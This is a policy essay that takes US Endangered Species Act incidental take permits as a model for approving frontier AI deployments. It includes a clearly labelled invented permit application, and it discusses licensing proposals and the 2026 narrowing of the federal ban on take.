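# Permits for incidental harm as a model for approving frontier AI deployment

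## How a permit for incidental harm works

An incidental take permit is a licence under the US Endangered Species Act, the main American law protecting wildlife at risk of extinction. It lets a body outside the federal government, such as a developer, power company or county, harm a stated amount of protected wildlife as a side effect of a lawful project. In exchange, the permit holder must follow a plan to reduce the harm, offset what remains, pay for the work and report the results. Congress created the permit in 1982. The US Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service (the wildlife agencies) grant and oversee the permits, and by 2021 they had approved more than 1,300 of the plans behind them.

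Incidental harm is harm that someone foresees but does not seek. The operator of a wind farm knows that the blades will kill some bats, and gains nothing from the deaths. Harm from releasing a powerful AI model is often incidental too, because the developer wants to offer a useful product and can predict that releasing it will cause some damage. A government could therefore, in principle, approve AI releases the way wildlife agencies approve wind farms. How well that would work depends a good deal on the details of the wildlife permit, and understanding the permit requires understanding the ban it lifts.

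### The ban on take

Congress passed the Act in 1973. Its central ban, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts*, makes it unlawful for any person under US jurisdiction to "take" an endangered animal. Taking includes killing, injuring, harassing, pursuing, trapping, capturing or collecting an animal, or attempting to do so, under the statutory definition reproduced in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Habitat Conservation Planning and Incidental Take Permit Processing Handbook* (2016). For decades, a regulation also counted destroying habitat as "harm" if it actually killed or injured animals. The government changed that definition in 2026.

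The ban protects each individual animal, so anyone who kills a single butterfly of a listed species violates it. A separate section of the Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the survival of a whole species. Karkkainen (2009), in *Endangered Species Protection in the United States*, describes how private landowners saw the ban. To them, it left no room for weighing costs against benefits and fell on people more or less by chance. An owner whose land happened to hold a listed species had to comply in full, while a neighbour who had cleared the same kind of habitat before the listing had no obligations.

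Many landowners risked violating the ban on take, since two-thirds of listed species have at least some habitat on private land, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plans*, a guide for applicants updated in July 2026. Before 1982, the agencies could permit take only for scientific research and certain conservation work. A housing project that would kill even a few listed animals could not legally proceed, no matter how much its developer offered to do for the rest of the species.

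### San Bruno Mountain

The permit for incidental harm grew out of a property dispute just south of San Francisco, recounted in the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Friends of Endangered Species, Inc. v. Jantzen* (1985). San Bruno Mountain had about 3,400 acres of undeveloped land, where the owners proposed in 1975 to build about 7,655 homes and two million square feet of offices and shops. Local residents opposed the plan, and the county cut it to 2,235 homes. In 1980 a lawsuit settlement set aside about two-thirds of the mountain for parks and one-third for development. Shortly afterwards, the Fish and Wildlife Service found an endangered butterfly, the Mission Blue, living on the mountain.

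That halted building for the moment, because any construction would kill or injure some butterflies, as the San Bruno Mountain Habitat Conservation Plan Steering Committee's *San Bruno Mountain Area Habitat Conservation Plan* (1982) acknowledged. The committee was an unusual mixture of the county, three cities, the landowners, state and federal wildlife officials, and the citizens' group that had led the opposition in 1975.

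The committee began with a two-year field study, which at one point employed 50 people to catch, mark, release and recapture butterflies. The committee estimated that about 18,000 adult Mission Blues lived on the mountain in the spring of 1981. It also found that leaving the mountain alone would not save the butterfly, because brush and gorse were spreading over the grassland where its food plants grow. The planners saw a significant risk that without intervention the Mission Blue would disappear from the mountain within 50 to 200 years.

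This made a bargain possible. Construction would destroy the habitat of 14% of the Mission Blue population, but the developers would have to restore at least a quarter of that habitat afterwards. The planners estimated that the disturbance on its own would raise the butterfly's likelihood of extinction by 2 to 5%. In return, the landowners would hand over 793 acres as permanent open space, and the owners of the new lots would pay $60,000 a year, indefinitely, towards maintaining the habitat, including controlling the brush.

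The Fish and Wildlife Service liked the proposal but had no power to approve it. Karkkainen recounts that California's members of Congress therefore persuaded their colleagues to change the law. The amendment passed in October 1982. The conference report called the San Bruno plan "the model" for the new permit and said the agencies should measure later plans against it. In March 1983 the Service issued the first permit, for San Bruno.

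An environmental group sued, arguing that the field workers had recaptured too few marked butterflies to support their conclusions. The Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge in 1985. It applied a lenient test, under which a court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its decision, but not whether its estimate of harm was right. The Service had known about the low recapture rate and addressed it openly. The judges also gave some weight to the Service's power to revoke or reconsider the permit if later monitoring produced unfavorable results.

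Camacho, Taylor and Kelly (2015), in *Lessons from Area-wide, Multi-agency Habitat Conservation Plans in California*, report an early test of the agreement, which Lindell Marsh, once the main developer's lawyer, recalled to them. Within weeks of the plan's approval, a landowner's contractor drilled an exploratory water well inside the protected habitat. The agreement had already set the damages for any such disturbance, and prompt payment settled the matter.

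### What the applicant submits and what the agency must find

A permit applicant must write a habitat conservation plan. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions*, which contains the 1982 amendment, requires the plan to specify the likely impact of the take, the steps the applicant will take to minimize and mitigate that impact, and the money available for those steps. The plan must also list the alternatives the applicant considered, the reasons for not using them, and any other measures the agency requires. Mitigation here means any measure that avoids, reduces or offsets the declared harm, such as moving a road, working outside the breeding season or buying habitat elsewhere.

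The agency then invites public comment for at least 30 days, and the information in the application is open to the public throughout. Before it can issue the permit it must make five findings:

1. The take will be incidental, meaning a side effect of an otherwise lawful activity and not its purpose.
2. The applicant will minimize and mitigate the impacts "to the maximum extent practicable".
3. The applicant will ensure adequate funding for the plan.
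4. The take will not "appreciably reduce" the species' chances of surviving and recovering in the wild. This is the survival limit.
5. The applicant will carry out whatever further measures the agency has required.

The agency may ask for other assurances that the applicant will implement the plan. Once it has those and has made the findings, it "shall issue the permit", so it must approve an application that has passed every test. Karkkainen instead treats approval as discretionary, because an earlier sentence in the same section says the government "may" permit take on terms of its choosing. The agency does have wide discretion, but mostly in deciding whether an application has passed. Camacho and colleagues point to the words "practicable", "adequate", "appreciably" and "appropriate", none of which has a numerical threshold, and conclude that they give the parties to a plan considerable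 flexibility to shape it.

The second and fourth findings are the most important. Under the fourth, an applicant gets no permit if the species' survival prospects would appreciably worsen, even after all practicable mitigation. The second requires that mitigation even when the expected harm is well below this limit. The 1973 ban protects every animal, whereas a permit allows some to be killed as long as the species can withstand the loss.

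Neither finding requires the species to end up better off. Karkkainen reads the legislative history as showing that Congress intended permits only for cases like San Bruno, where both the landowner and the butterflies stood to gain. The enacted text requires less than that, and critics cited by Camacho and colleagues have objected that it has no net-benefit test.

The statute has fairly few provisions for the period after approval. The agency sets the reporting requirements it thinks necessary to check the permit holder's compliance, and it "shall revoke" the permit if it finds that the holder is not complying. In any prosecution or lawsuit over take, the holder must prove that a valid permit covered the take.

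The agencies set many of the remaining details in their own rules. Under a 2000 policy, each plan should include explicit biological goals and two kinds of monitoring. Compliance monitoring checks whether the permit holder does what the permit requires, and effectiveness monitoring measures how much harm occurs and whether the mitigation works. The policy also covers adaptive management, in which the protective measures change by a set procedure as monitoring results come in. Under the No Surprises guarantee, adopted in a 1998 rule, the government promises not to demand more money, land or restrictions from a compliant permit holder if unforeseen problems arise.

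### An ordinary case: a wind farm and its bats

Wind turbines kill bats, including species already devastated by a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome. The northern long-eared bat has declined by as much as 90% in some places. Wind companies have had to take bat deaths seriously since 2009, when a dead Indiana bat, an endangered species, was first recorded at a wind farm. *The costs of wind energy permitting compliance actions for regulated bats* (Newman and Surrey, 2025) collects 25 habitat conservation plans for individual wind projects and the numbers in each.

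The Green River wind project has about 74 turbines and a capacity of 194 megawatts, the median in the set. Its 2022 plan provides for the deaths of 120 bats of two species, the Indiana bat and the northern long-eared bat, over 30 years, an average of four a year.

A company planning a project like this first asks the nearest Fish and Wildlife Service office which listed species use the site. It then decides whether to apply for a permit. Applying is voluntary, and a project that can avoid take completely does not need a permit, but a company that kills a listed bat without one risks breaking the law. If the company applies, it writes the plan, usually through consultants and with advice from the agency's biologists.

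The plan estimates how many bats will die and sets out how the company will reduce those deaths and compensate for the rest. The main way to reduce them is curtailment, which means stopping or slowing the turbines when the risk is highest. To compensate for the remaining deaths, most of the plans from the region that includes Green River relied on buying land for habitat, while the four from the other region in the study relied on putting gates on known hibernation sites.

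The agency then writes an opinion on whether the permit would jeopardise the species, completes an environmental review, takes public comments and records its findings on the statutory criteria. If the findings are favourable, the agency issues the permit and the company may operate under the permit's terms.

Across the 25 plans, the median projected cost was $4.68 million over the life of the permit. Newman and Surrey put the median at $1.64 million for compensatory mitigation and $3.15 million for fatality monitoring, so companies expected to spend nearly twice as much on monitoring bat deaths as on compensating for them. Applying the study's median rates to Green River gives a rough estimate of $1.5 to $1.8 million for compensation and $2.0 to $3.0 million for monitoring, depending on whether one scales by bats or by megawatts. All these figures are based on forecasts in planning documents,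 not actual spending. They also exclude the value of the electricity lost when turbines are curtailed, which could be significant.

Monitoring is expensive because deaths are rare and carcasses are hard to find. If searchers have a one-in-five chance of finding any particular dead bat, they will find none in about 41% of years in which four die (0.8⁴), so finding no carcasses is weak evidence that no bats died. The Fish and Wildlife Service therefore requires companies to use a statistical method called Evidence of Absence, which combines the number of carcasses found with the probability of detecting one to estimate how many bats died. To get a usable estimate, a company has to raise the detection probability by clearing the ground around turbines and searching it often.

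The results go to the agency in monitoring reports. NOAA Fisheries' *Permits for the Incidental Taking of Endangered and Threatened Species*, the marine agency's guide to its part of the programme, requires at least an annual report for every permit, with monthly or even 24-hour reports where the risk or uncertainty is greatest. The San Bruno plan also called for annual reports. For a wind farm, the key comparison is between the estimated deaths so far and the permitted total, which is 120 at Green River.

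Other projects got very different allowances. North Allegheny's plan allows 4 bat deaths in 25 years, and Meadow Lake's allows 894 in 29. Project size explains only part of the difference. Headwaters, at 200 megawatts, has an allowance of 589 bats over 27 years. Fowler Ridge is nearly four times as large but has an allowance of 184 over 21 years, though its permit covers one species and Headwaters' covers two. Each allowance is based on an estimate for its site, and the agencies apply no standard rate of bats per turbine.

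### The size of the programme

Few applicants came forward at first. Karkkainen counts 14 approved plans in the decade to 1992, as do Camacho and colleagues, though the agencies' handbook lists only 10 for the first ten years. Karkkainen argues that developers stayed away because plans were expensive, the science was shaky, approval was uncertain, and the Fish and Wildlife Service enforced the ban so weakly that most could build without a permit and go unpunished. Under President Clinton, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt set out to enforce the ban more firmly and to offer plans as the alternative. The handbook records 225 completed plans from 1992 to 1997, and more than 500 by 2009, covering about 46 million acres.

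The later counts are not fully consistent. Camacho and colleagues found at least 696 plans, with 822 permits, in the Fish and Wildlife Service's database in January 2015. There are more permits than plans because one plan can support several permits, for instance when a county and its cities each need one. The handbook gives about 1,100 approved plans at the end of 2016. The database relied on self-reporting and was incomplete, so the agencies probably did not approve 400 plans in those two years. Newman and Surrey cite more than 1,300 plans for 2021, the most recent of these counts.

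Most plans are small. Of 670 plans in 2011, 99 covered a whole area such as a county, and the rest were mainly for single projects. But a 2009 evaluation that Camacho and colleagues cite found that 9% of the plans accounted for 99.3% of the acres. Many of the plans from the 1990s are in California, Florida and Texas, where development was fast and many species were threatened. The permitted activities range from logging, mining and fishing to a homeowner's building work.

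### The corresponding terms for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, by selected customers or inside the developer's own company, so a developer that uses a new model for its own research has deployed it. Deployment approval is a public authority's permission to deploy a model. An AI deployment permit is a hypothetical form of approval, based on wildlife permits, that would allow a developer to deploy a model with declared side effects and binding mitigation.

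## What an AI deployment permit of this kind would contain

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several schemes that would require developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. Most borrow from the regulation of aircraft, drugs or nuclear power, and nobody appears to have modelled one on the incidental take permit. The AI deployment permit therefore draws on two separate literatures, AI licensing and wildlife conservation.

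### Proposals for approving frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) is an influential early proposal by 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that frontier models need special rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and capabilities spread quickly from one developer to others. One option it discusses is a deployment licence, which a developer would need to release a frontier model widely and would keep only by continuing to meet a set of safety standards. It also considers a licence for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. The paper says licensing could be excessive for the models available in 2023, and reserves it for activities that might cause large-scale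 harm.

Anderljung and colleagues also sketched how the assessed risk would determine whether and how a model is released. If severe risks were very unlikely, the developer would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model carefully, perhaps for 12 months. If some uses were dangerous, the developer would add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If no safeguard could reliably reduce the remaining severe risks, the developer would not release the model.

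*Certified Safe* (2024), written during a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, turns the general idea into a full procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer would need the agency's approval to move from each phase of the work to the next. During training, the agency and the developer would write a "certification basis" listing every requirement for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of its use, and the agency could later order a recall. The paper acknowledges that its main weakness is the lack, so far, of a complete list of requirements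 for a safe model and of reliable experiments for testing them.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is more doubtful. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Under this combination, firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. They also have reason to behave well after one approval, because they will soon need another.

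Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because regulators know what the product is, who makes it and, mostly, what can go wrong. Doctors have studied drug-related liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely it is. Frontier AI fits less well. A customer can modify an approved model until it behaves quite differently, and the company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it. There may also be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible, and Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments could try parts of it without committing to a whole "FDA".

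More recent versions mostly keep the same basic question. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval for particular runs. A developer might have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a run is "acceptably safe". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a growing focus on safety cases in deployment decisions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme would be constitutional in the United States. The Rockefeller Center at Dartmouth College (2026) published a proposal for a federal agency that would require transparency from low-risk systems, audits of higher-impact ones, and expert board review of the most consequential ones before deployment.

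A few writers have borrowed from other parts of environmental law. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for computing power, weighted by risk and modelled on the European market in carbon emissions. Computing power is much easier to measure than harm, but a permit to use it would not identify who is likely to get hurt. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* draws on a Vermont law that charges companies for past climate damage, so its model applies after the harm has happened.

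### Showing safety and declaring harm

An applicant for an incidental harm permit assumes that harm will occur and must state how much, to whom, and what it will do about it, whereas a developer seeking a safety approval must show that its product is acceptably safe. The US government drew on the same assumption when it explained its 2026 change to the definition of "harm". It said the permit covers take that is inevitable in the pursuit of something else, as when a boat fishing for a common species also catches an endangered one (Federal Register, 2026).

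A safety regulator also tolerates some harm, since a product can be "acceptably safe" without being harmless. It approves a product if the harm expected after the developer has added safeguards is below a threshold. A permitting agency also has a ceiling, which for wildlife is the survival limit, but an applicant below the ceiling must still reduce the expected harm as far as practicable and offset the remainder. The permit then allows the applicant to cause only the amount of harm it declared. If a company declares harm equal to a tenth of the ceiling and causes twice that much, it has exceeded its permit, even though it is still at only a fifth of the ceiling.

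A permit for incidental harm is morally less comfortable than a safety approval, because the agency that issues it knowingly accepts the harm and writes down the amount. *The Developing Law of AI* observes that societies choose to take risks, preferably small ones, but to avoid harms.

Drug approval falls in between. Regulators approve many drugs that they expect to injure some patients. They require trials to reveal the side effects, make the company list them on the label, and collect reports of injuries after launch. The harm is therefore declared, as it is in a habitat conservation plan. But a drug must also work, so the regulator can weigh its side effects against its benefits, and the patient who bears the risk usually stands to gain. A wildlife agency does not judge whether a housing estate is worth building, and the species it harms does not benefit from the housing.

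Much of the harm from AI falls on people who, like the butterflies, are bystanders to the permitted activity. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written by a model may never have used the model. Drug approval also doesn't specify how much harm is allowed. If liver injuries mount up, the regulator can change the label or take the drug off the market, but no particular number of injuries puts the company in breach. Nor does the company have to offset the injuries as a condition of approval.

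### Translating the clauses

Most of the wildlife permit's clauses have a fairly obvious AI counterpart:

| Wildlife permit | AI deployment permit |
|---|---|
| The law bans the take of protected animals | The law bans deployment of covered models without a permit |
| The take is a side effect of a lawful project | The harm is a side effect of a lawful service |
| The applicant estimates the take | The developer estimates each kind of harm and says who will bear it |
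| The applicant minimizes and mitigates the impact | The developer adds safeguards and offsets the harm that remains |
| The applicant ensures adequate funding | The developer sets money aside before release |
| The applicant lists the alternatives it considered | The developer compares its plan with a smaller, later or more restricted release |
| The take stays within the survival limit | Total harm stays below a ceiling, whatever the developer offers in return |
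| The public comments on the application | The public comments on a version without security-sensitive details |
| The holder monitors compliance and effectiveness | The developer and outside auditors check the safeguards and measure the harm |
| Adaptive management changes the measures as results come in | The permit states which results will trigger which new restrictions |
| The No Surprises guarantee limits new demands | The agency promises not to add certain costs for a fixed period |
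| The agency revokes the permit for non-compliance | The developer must withdraw the model |

The ceiling on harm is the hardest clause to adapt to AI. Biologists can ask whether a given number of deaths makes a species' extinction appreciably more likely. There is no similar natural limit on how many fraud victims a government may tolerate, so legislators would have to choose the ceiling themselves, probably a separate one for each kind of harm.

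The estimate of harm needs to be justified. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and that outside experts review the result. For example, if a company concludes that its model cannot do something dangerous because it failed to do so in a test, the company is assuming that the testers tried hard enough. An AI permit could require the same justification and review for each declared harm. The estimate should also count only the harm that the model adds. Anderljung and colleagues similarly propose judging dangerous capabilities against what people could already do without the model.

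The developer would write the first draft of all this, as applicants for wildlife permits do. This could suit AI if, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes, regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. But the paper also assumes that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Such regulators would be poorly placed to negotiate over a plan the developer has written, so the paper calls for close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' capacity.

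A wildlife permit also protects its holder legally for the take it covers. An AI permit could offer similar protection, although legislators would have to decide whether it shielded the developer only from the regulator or also from lawsuits by victims. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball to protect certified developers from liability. One version would give full protection only for harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, and weaken or remove it above that. If a permit declared an allowance for harm, that allowance would be a natural threshold.

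### An invented application

The company, the model and the numbers in the application below are invented, and the numbers are not estimates of the harm any real model causes.

Fernhill AI applies to release Wren, a general-purpose assistant, to 50 million users in the United States. People will use Wren for writing, programming, research and everyday questions. Fernhill will run the model on its own servers and will not publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour and that anyone would need to run a copy. The company declares three kinds of harm:

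| People harmed per year | Without safeguards | With safeguards (the allowance) | Compensation per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims of fraud committed with Wren's help | 15,000 | 6,000 | $5,000 | $30 million |
| People who need hospital treatment after following its medical advice | 1,000 | 400 | $25,000 | $10 million |
| People harmed by false statements it makes about them | 5,000 | 2,500 | $2,000 | $5 million |

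- Mitigation: Fernhill will screen requests for signs of fraud and verify the identity of anyone who uses Wren to send messages in bulk. Wren will direct users with urgent symptoms to emergency services. Fernhill will correct false statements about a person within 48 hours of a valid complaint. Victims can claim compensation whether or not they are users.
- Alternatives: A release to verified businesses only would cut the number of fraud victims to about 1,000 a year, but 45 million of the 50 million users would lose access. Fernhill rejects this option as impracticable.
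- Funding: Before release, Fernhill will place $105 million in a trust that it does not control, made up of $90 million for two years of compensation and $15 million for monitoring.
- Monitoring: An outside auditor will test the safeguards every month. Investigators will also trace a random sample of 2,000 fraud reports a year to find out whether Wren was involved. Fernhill will publish the results every quarter.
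- Triggers: If any harm reaches 75% of its yearly allowance, Fernhill will restrict the features most responsible. At 100%, it will stop accepting new users until the agency has reviewed the permit.
- Term: Two years. Fernhill will apply again before making any change that it expects to raise a declared harm by more than 10%.

The money comes to about $1.05 per user per year, so the permit might not be very expensive for a company of this size. The application is still open to criticism, because the rejected alternative would prevent five-sixths of the fraud and Fernhill gives no figures to show that the alternative would cost too much.

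The monitoring also looks thin. The wind companies in the previous section expected to spend nearly twice as much on monitoring as on compensation, whereas Fernhill plans to spend a sixth as much on monitoring as on compensation. Suppose that Americans file two million fraud reports a year, another invented number, and that every victim files one. If Wren contributes to 6,000 of them, a sample of 2,000 reports will include about six of those cases on average. Even if investigators could always tell whether Wren was involved, an auditor who raised the alarm at nine cases would raise a false alarm in about 15% of years and would miss a doubling of the harm about 16% of the time.

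A safety case for the same model might never mention these 6,000 people. Under the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues sketched, Fernhill could release Wren without further restrictions from frontier AI rules if the model did not pose severe risks to public safety, though other laws would still apply. Fernhill's permit application, however, does not show that Wren cannot help someone build a biological weapon, so a government that adopted the permit would still need a separate safety test for catastrophes.

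### Individual and general permits

Requiring a full application for every AI release would be unworkable. Environmental agencies have long avoided this problem by issuing general permits as well as specific ones, which are often called individual permits. Biber and Ruhl (2016) analyse both types in *The Permit Power Revisited*. For an individual permit, the applicant submits detailed evidence about one project and may not begin until the agency approves. For a general permit, the agency assesses a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone whose project fits the category may go ahead, sometimes after sending a notice. Biber and Ruhl describe an activity that needs an individual permit as "prohibited until permitted" and one covered by a general permit as "permitted until prohibited".

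Their rule for choosing between them depends on how much harm the activity risks and how much that harm varies from case to case. General permits suit activities where both are low, and individual permits suit those where both are high. The other combinations call for something intermediate, such as a notice with a waiting period during which the agency can demand a full application. AI releases might sort roughly as follows:

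| | Similar from case to case | Very different from case to case |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | General permit: a minor update to a model that already has a permit | Intermediate: an app built on a permitted model |
| High risk | Intermediate: a second company hosting a well-studied model with the same safeguards | Individual permit: a new frontier model, the publication of its weights, or its first use inside the company for AI research |

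The number of individual permits would probably be manageable, since few companies can afford to train frontier models. Apps are more difficult because Biber and Ruhl's condition for a general permit is that the harm is low both individually and cumulatively, and 100,000 apps that give dubious medical advice may do a lot of damage together even if each does little. One solution would be to count harm from apps against the allowance of the company that supplies the model. That company could then pass its permit conditions on to its customers, though it would need to know what they were doing with the model.

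*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. A permit could likewise give a company one allowance for harm from all its models, much as some habitat conservation plans cover a whole county. The agency would then not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which Carpenter and Ezell regard as a serious problem. But a large allowance could hide one unusually harmful model among several good ones.

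Permits affect competition because, as Biber and Ruhl point out, much of the cost of obtaining one is fixed, which weighs most heavily on small firms, and renewing a permit is easier than getting a first one. General permits reduce this burden, but Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, object that agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse them in practice, though they accept Biber and Ruhl's theory. An understaffed AI agency would face the same temptation to approve whole categories of deployments that deserved closer review.

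### The case for the design

The strongest argument for the permit is probably that it would require information that nobody now has to produce. The field study at San Bruno produced such information about the Mission Blue butterfly. AI developers already know a good deal about their products, but Carpenter and Ezell describe their disclosure as inconsistent and incomplete. A permit would require developers to publish estimates in a form that others could compare. An agency could also add up the estimates from all its applicants to see how much fraud the whole industry expected to assist. Biber and Ruhl emphasise this kind of aggregation as an advantage of individual permits.

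The permit would also give companies less reason to hide the harm they expect. A developer that admits in a safety case that thousands of people will be defrauded gives the regulator a reason to refuse. Under a permit, only declared harm would be covered. Companies might then ask for far more than they need, but charging for the allowance would discourage this. Suppose that a company pays c dollars in advance for each victim it declares, with no refunds, and a penalty of p dollars for each victim above the declared number. To minimise its expected costs, it should declare a number that it has a c/p chance of exceeding. If Fernhill paid $5,000 for each declared fraud victim and $50,000 for each additional one, it would do best to choose a number it expected to exceed in one year out of ten. The agency would then learn something about the company's private forecast. This works only if the agency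 can count the victims, or at least estimate their number without bias.

Finally, a permit would turn promises into legal conditions. A company that dropped a safeguard could lose its permission to deploy the model, whereas abandoning a voluntary commitment mainly risks embarrassment. The conditions would also protect developers, who would know in advance what the government expected. Developers lacked that assurance in the summer of 2026, when US officials were reviewing frontier models under an executive order and two major releases were interrupted or delayed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release." Cato opposes government vetting of models altogether, but a permit with written findings and conditions would answer this complaint.

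It is less certain how well developers would comply with the permit's conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The FDA is large and experienced and can take a drug off the market, so a new AI agency would be unlikely to do better at first.

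## The prohibition that makes a permit necessary

Revoking a permit can stop a project only if continuing without it would be illegal. Otherwise, the company would also have had little reason to apply for one. A permit system for AI deployment therefore needs a law that makes deployment, or the harm it causes, illegal without a permit.

The early history of the wildlife permit fits this, since few landowners applied until the Interior Department set out to enforce the ban on take more firmly in the 1990s. The government also made the permits more generous in those years, so stricter enforcement probably explains only part of the rise in applications. A clearer test began in September 2026, when the agencies stopped treating most of the harm covered by these plans as illegal.

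### How the ban came to cover habitat

"Harm" is one of ten verbs in the Act's definition of "take", and Congress did not define it. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a regulation under which harm included damaging the environment badly enough to injure or kill wildlife. It tightened the wording in 1981 because some people could have read the first version as banning habitat changes that injured no animal. Under the new wording, destroying habitat counted as harm only if it actually killed or injured wildlife, for example by leaving animals unable to breed, feed or find shelter. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999.

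This mattered a great deal to landowners, because loggers are much more likely to cut down trees that owls nest in than to shoot owls. *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition* (2026), a post on the legal blog Endangered Species Law and Policy, describes the definition as the main way the Act affected private activity. Penalties for take include fines and imprisonment, and according to the National Law Review, private citizens can also sue violators.

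Landowners and timber interests challenged the definition, but the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in 1995 in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter of Communities for a Great Oregon*. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "harm", the Act's broad purpose, and the permit that Congress had created in 1982. It treated the permit as evidence that the ban was broad, because hardly anyone would need permission to harm animals by accident if the Act banned only deliberate attacks on them.

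After *Sweet Home*, the owner of a forest with owls in it had roughly three choices: leave the trees standing, cut them and risk prosecution, or apply for a permit, which could be the best choice even if it was expensive.

### The ban shrinks

The agencies published their rescission of the definition in the Federal Register on 14 July 2026, after receiving about 358,000 public comments, and it took effect on 14 September. They now hold that changing habitat is not take, even if animals die as a result. The Department of the Interior (2026) said the change would restore the Act's original intent and reduce burdens on landowners.

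The agencies' reasoning also extends well beyond habitat, as the law firm Holland & Hart pointed out in July. The agencies adopted Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Sweet Home*, which limits take to acts "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". The Fish and Wildlife Service's director, Brian Nesvik, sent staff a memo applying this test on the day the rule took effect. *USFWS clarifies ESA 'take' interpretation* (Fortozo, 2026) reports one of the memo's examples, in which cutting down a tree full of roosting bats is take only if the logger does so to kill or capture them. *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) quotes another example, "A vessel that inadvertently strikes a whale has not taken it". The marine agency has issued a similar memo.

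By this test, neither of the wildlife projects described earlier would seem to need a permit. The Green River company doesn't run its wind turbines to kill bats, so it could kill the 120 bats, or 1,200, without breaking the ban. The builders at San Bruno weren't trying to harm the butterflies on the hillside, so they could have gone ahead without giving up land or paying to maintain the habitat, at least under this part of federal law.

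Some incidental take would still need a permit, such as a fishing boat's unavoidable catch of an endangered species. The crew mean to catch the fish in their net, and under the memo the catch counts as take even if they don't know the species is protected. But few of the approved plans are about fishing.

### What happens to the permits

Permits issued before the rule took effect remain valid, and the agencies will not re-examine them. The agencies argue that reopening old permits would upset settled expectations and take an immense amount of time for speculative gains. They also cite the No Surprises guarantee.

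The guarantee does not oblige the holder to keep the permit. The agencies say that a company whose permit requires it to offset only damage to habitat may return the permit and stop paying. Some conservation obligations may remain, because they are attached to the land and bind later owners too. An AI developer in the same position could switch off its safeguards the next day, but might not recover money it had already placed in a trust.

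New applicants can leave habitat out. They no longer have to describe the effect on habitat, explain how they will reduce it or consider less damaging alternatives. The agencies' explanation amounts to a statement of the premise of this section: the permit covers whatever the ban covers, so where the Act bans nothing, "no ITP, conservation plan, or other instrument, is required". (An ITP is an incidental take permit.)

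Several commenters warned that landowners would therefore stop applying. The agencies did not really dispute this, and their economic analysis depends on it. They estimated that people would save $361 million or $521 million a year, depending on the discount rate, by spending less on preparing, negotiating and carrying out habitat conservation plans. Landowners can still do this work voluntarily, but the agencies evidently expect many not to.

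The firms that restore habitat and sell the results to permit applicants seem to expect the same. Commenters estimated that about $483 million had been spent on species habitat so far, and that the proposal alone had discouraged another $300 million of planned investment. These commenters opposed the rule, and some had money at stake. The agencies replied that there was too much uncertainty for reliable figures, and that the firms had been earning "regulatory rents", meaning income that existed only because of an unlawful rule. Both sides thus agree that the legal requirement created much of the demand.

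None of this is yet evidence of what landowners will actually do. Habitat conservation plans often take years to prepare, so less than three months is too short a time to judge from the number of applications. Some demand will probably survive too:

- Projects that need federal funding or approval must still avoid jeopardising a species or damaging its officially designated critical habitat.
- Some states have their own bans. Commenters named New Mexico and Oregon as states whose definitions include changes to habitat.
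- Private citizens can still sue. Courts no longer have to defer to the agencies' reading of the Act, so a judge could decide that a wind farm is taking bats even though the Fish and Wildlife Service disagrees.

The threat of private lawsuits gives a cautious company a reason to keep a permit even if the government thinks the company does not need one. This qualifies the premise, because a permit keeps some force as long as its holder fears that somebody could enforce a ban.

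### The legal dispute

Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court ended this practice and told courts to determine the best reading for themselves. The agencies argue that the old definition is not the best reading, and that the Court in *Sweet Home* found only that it was a reasonable one.

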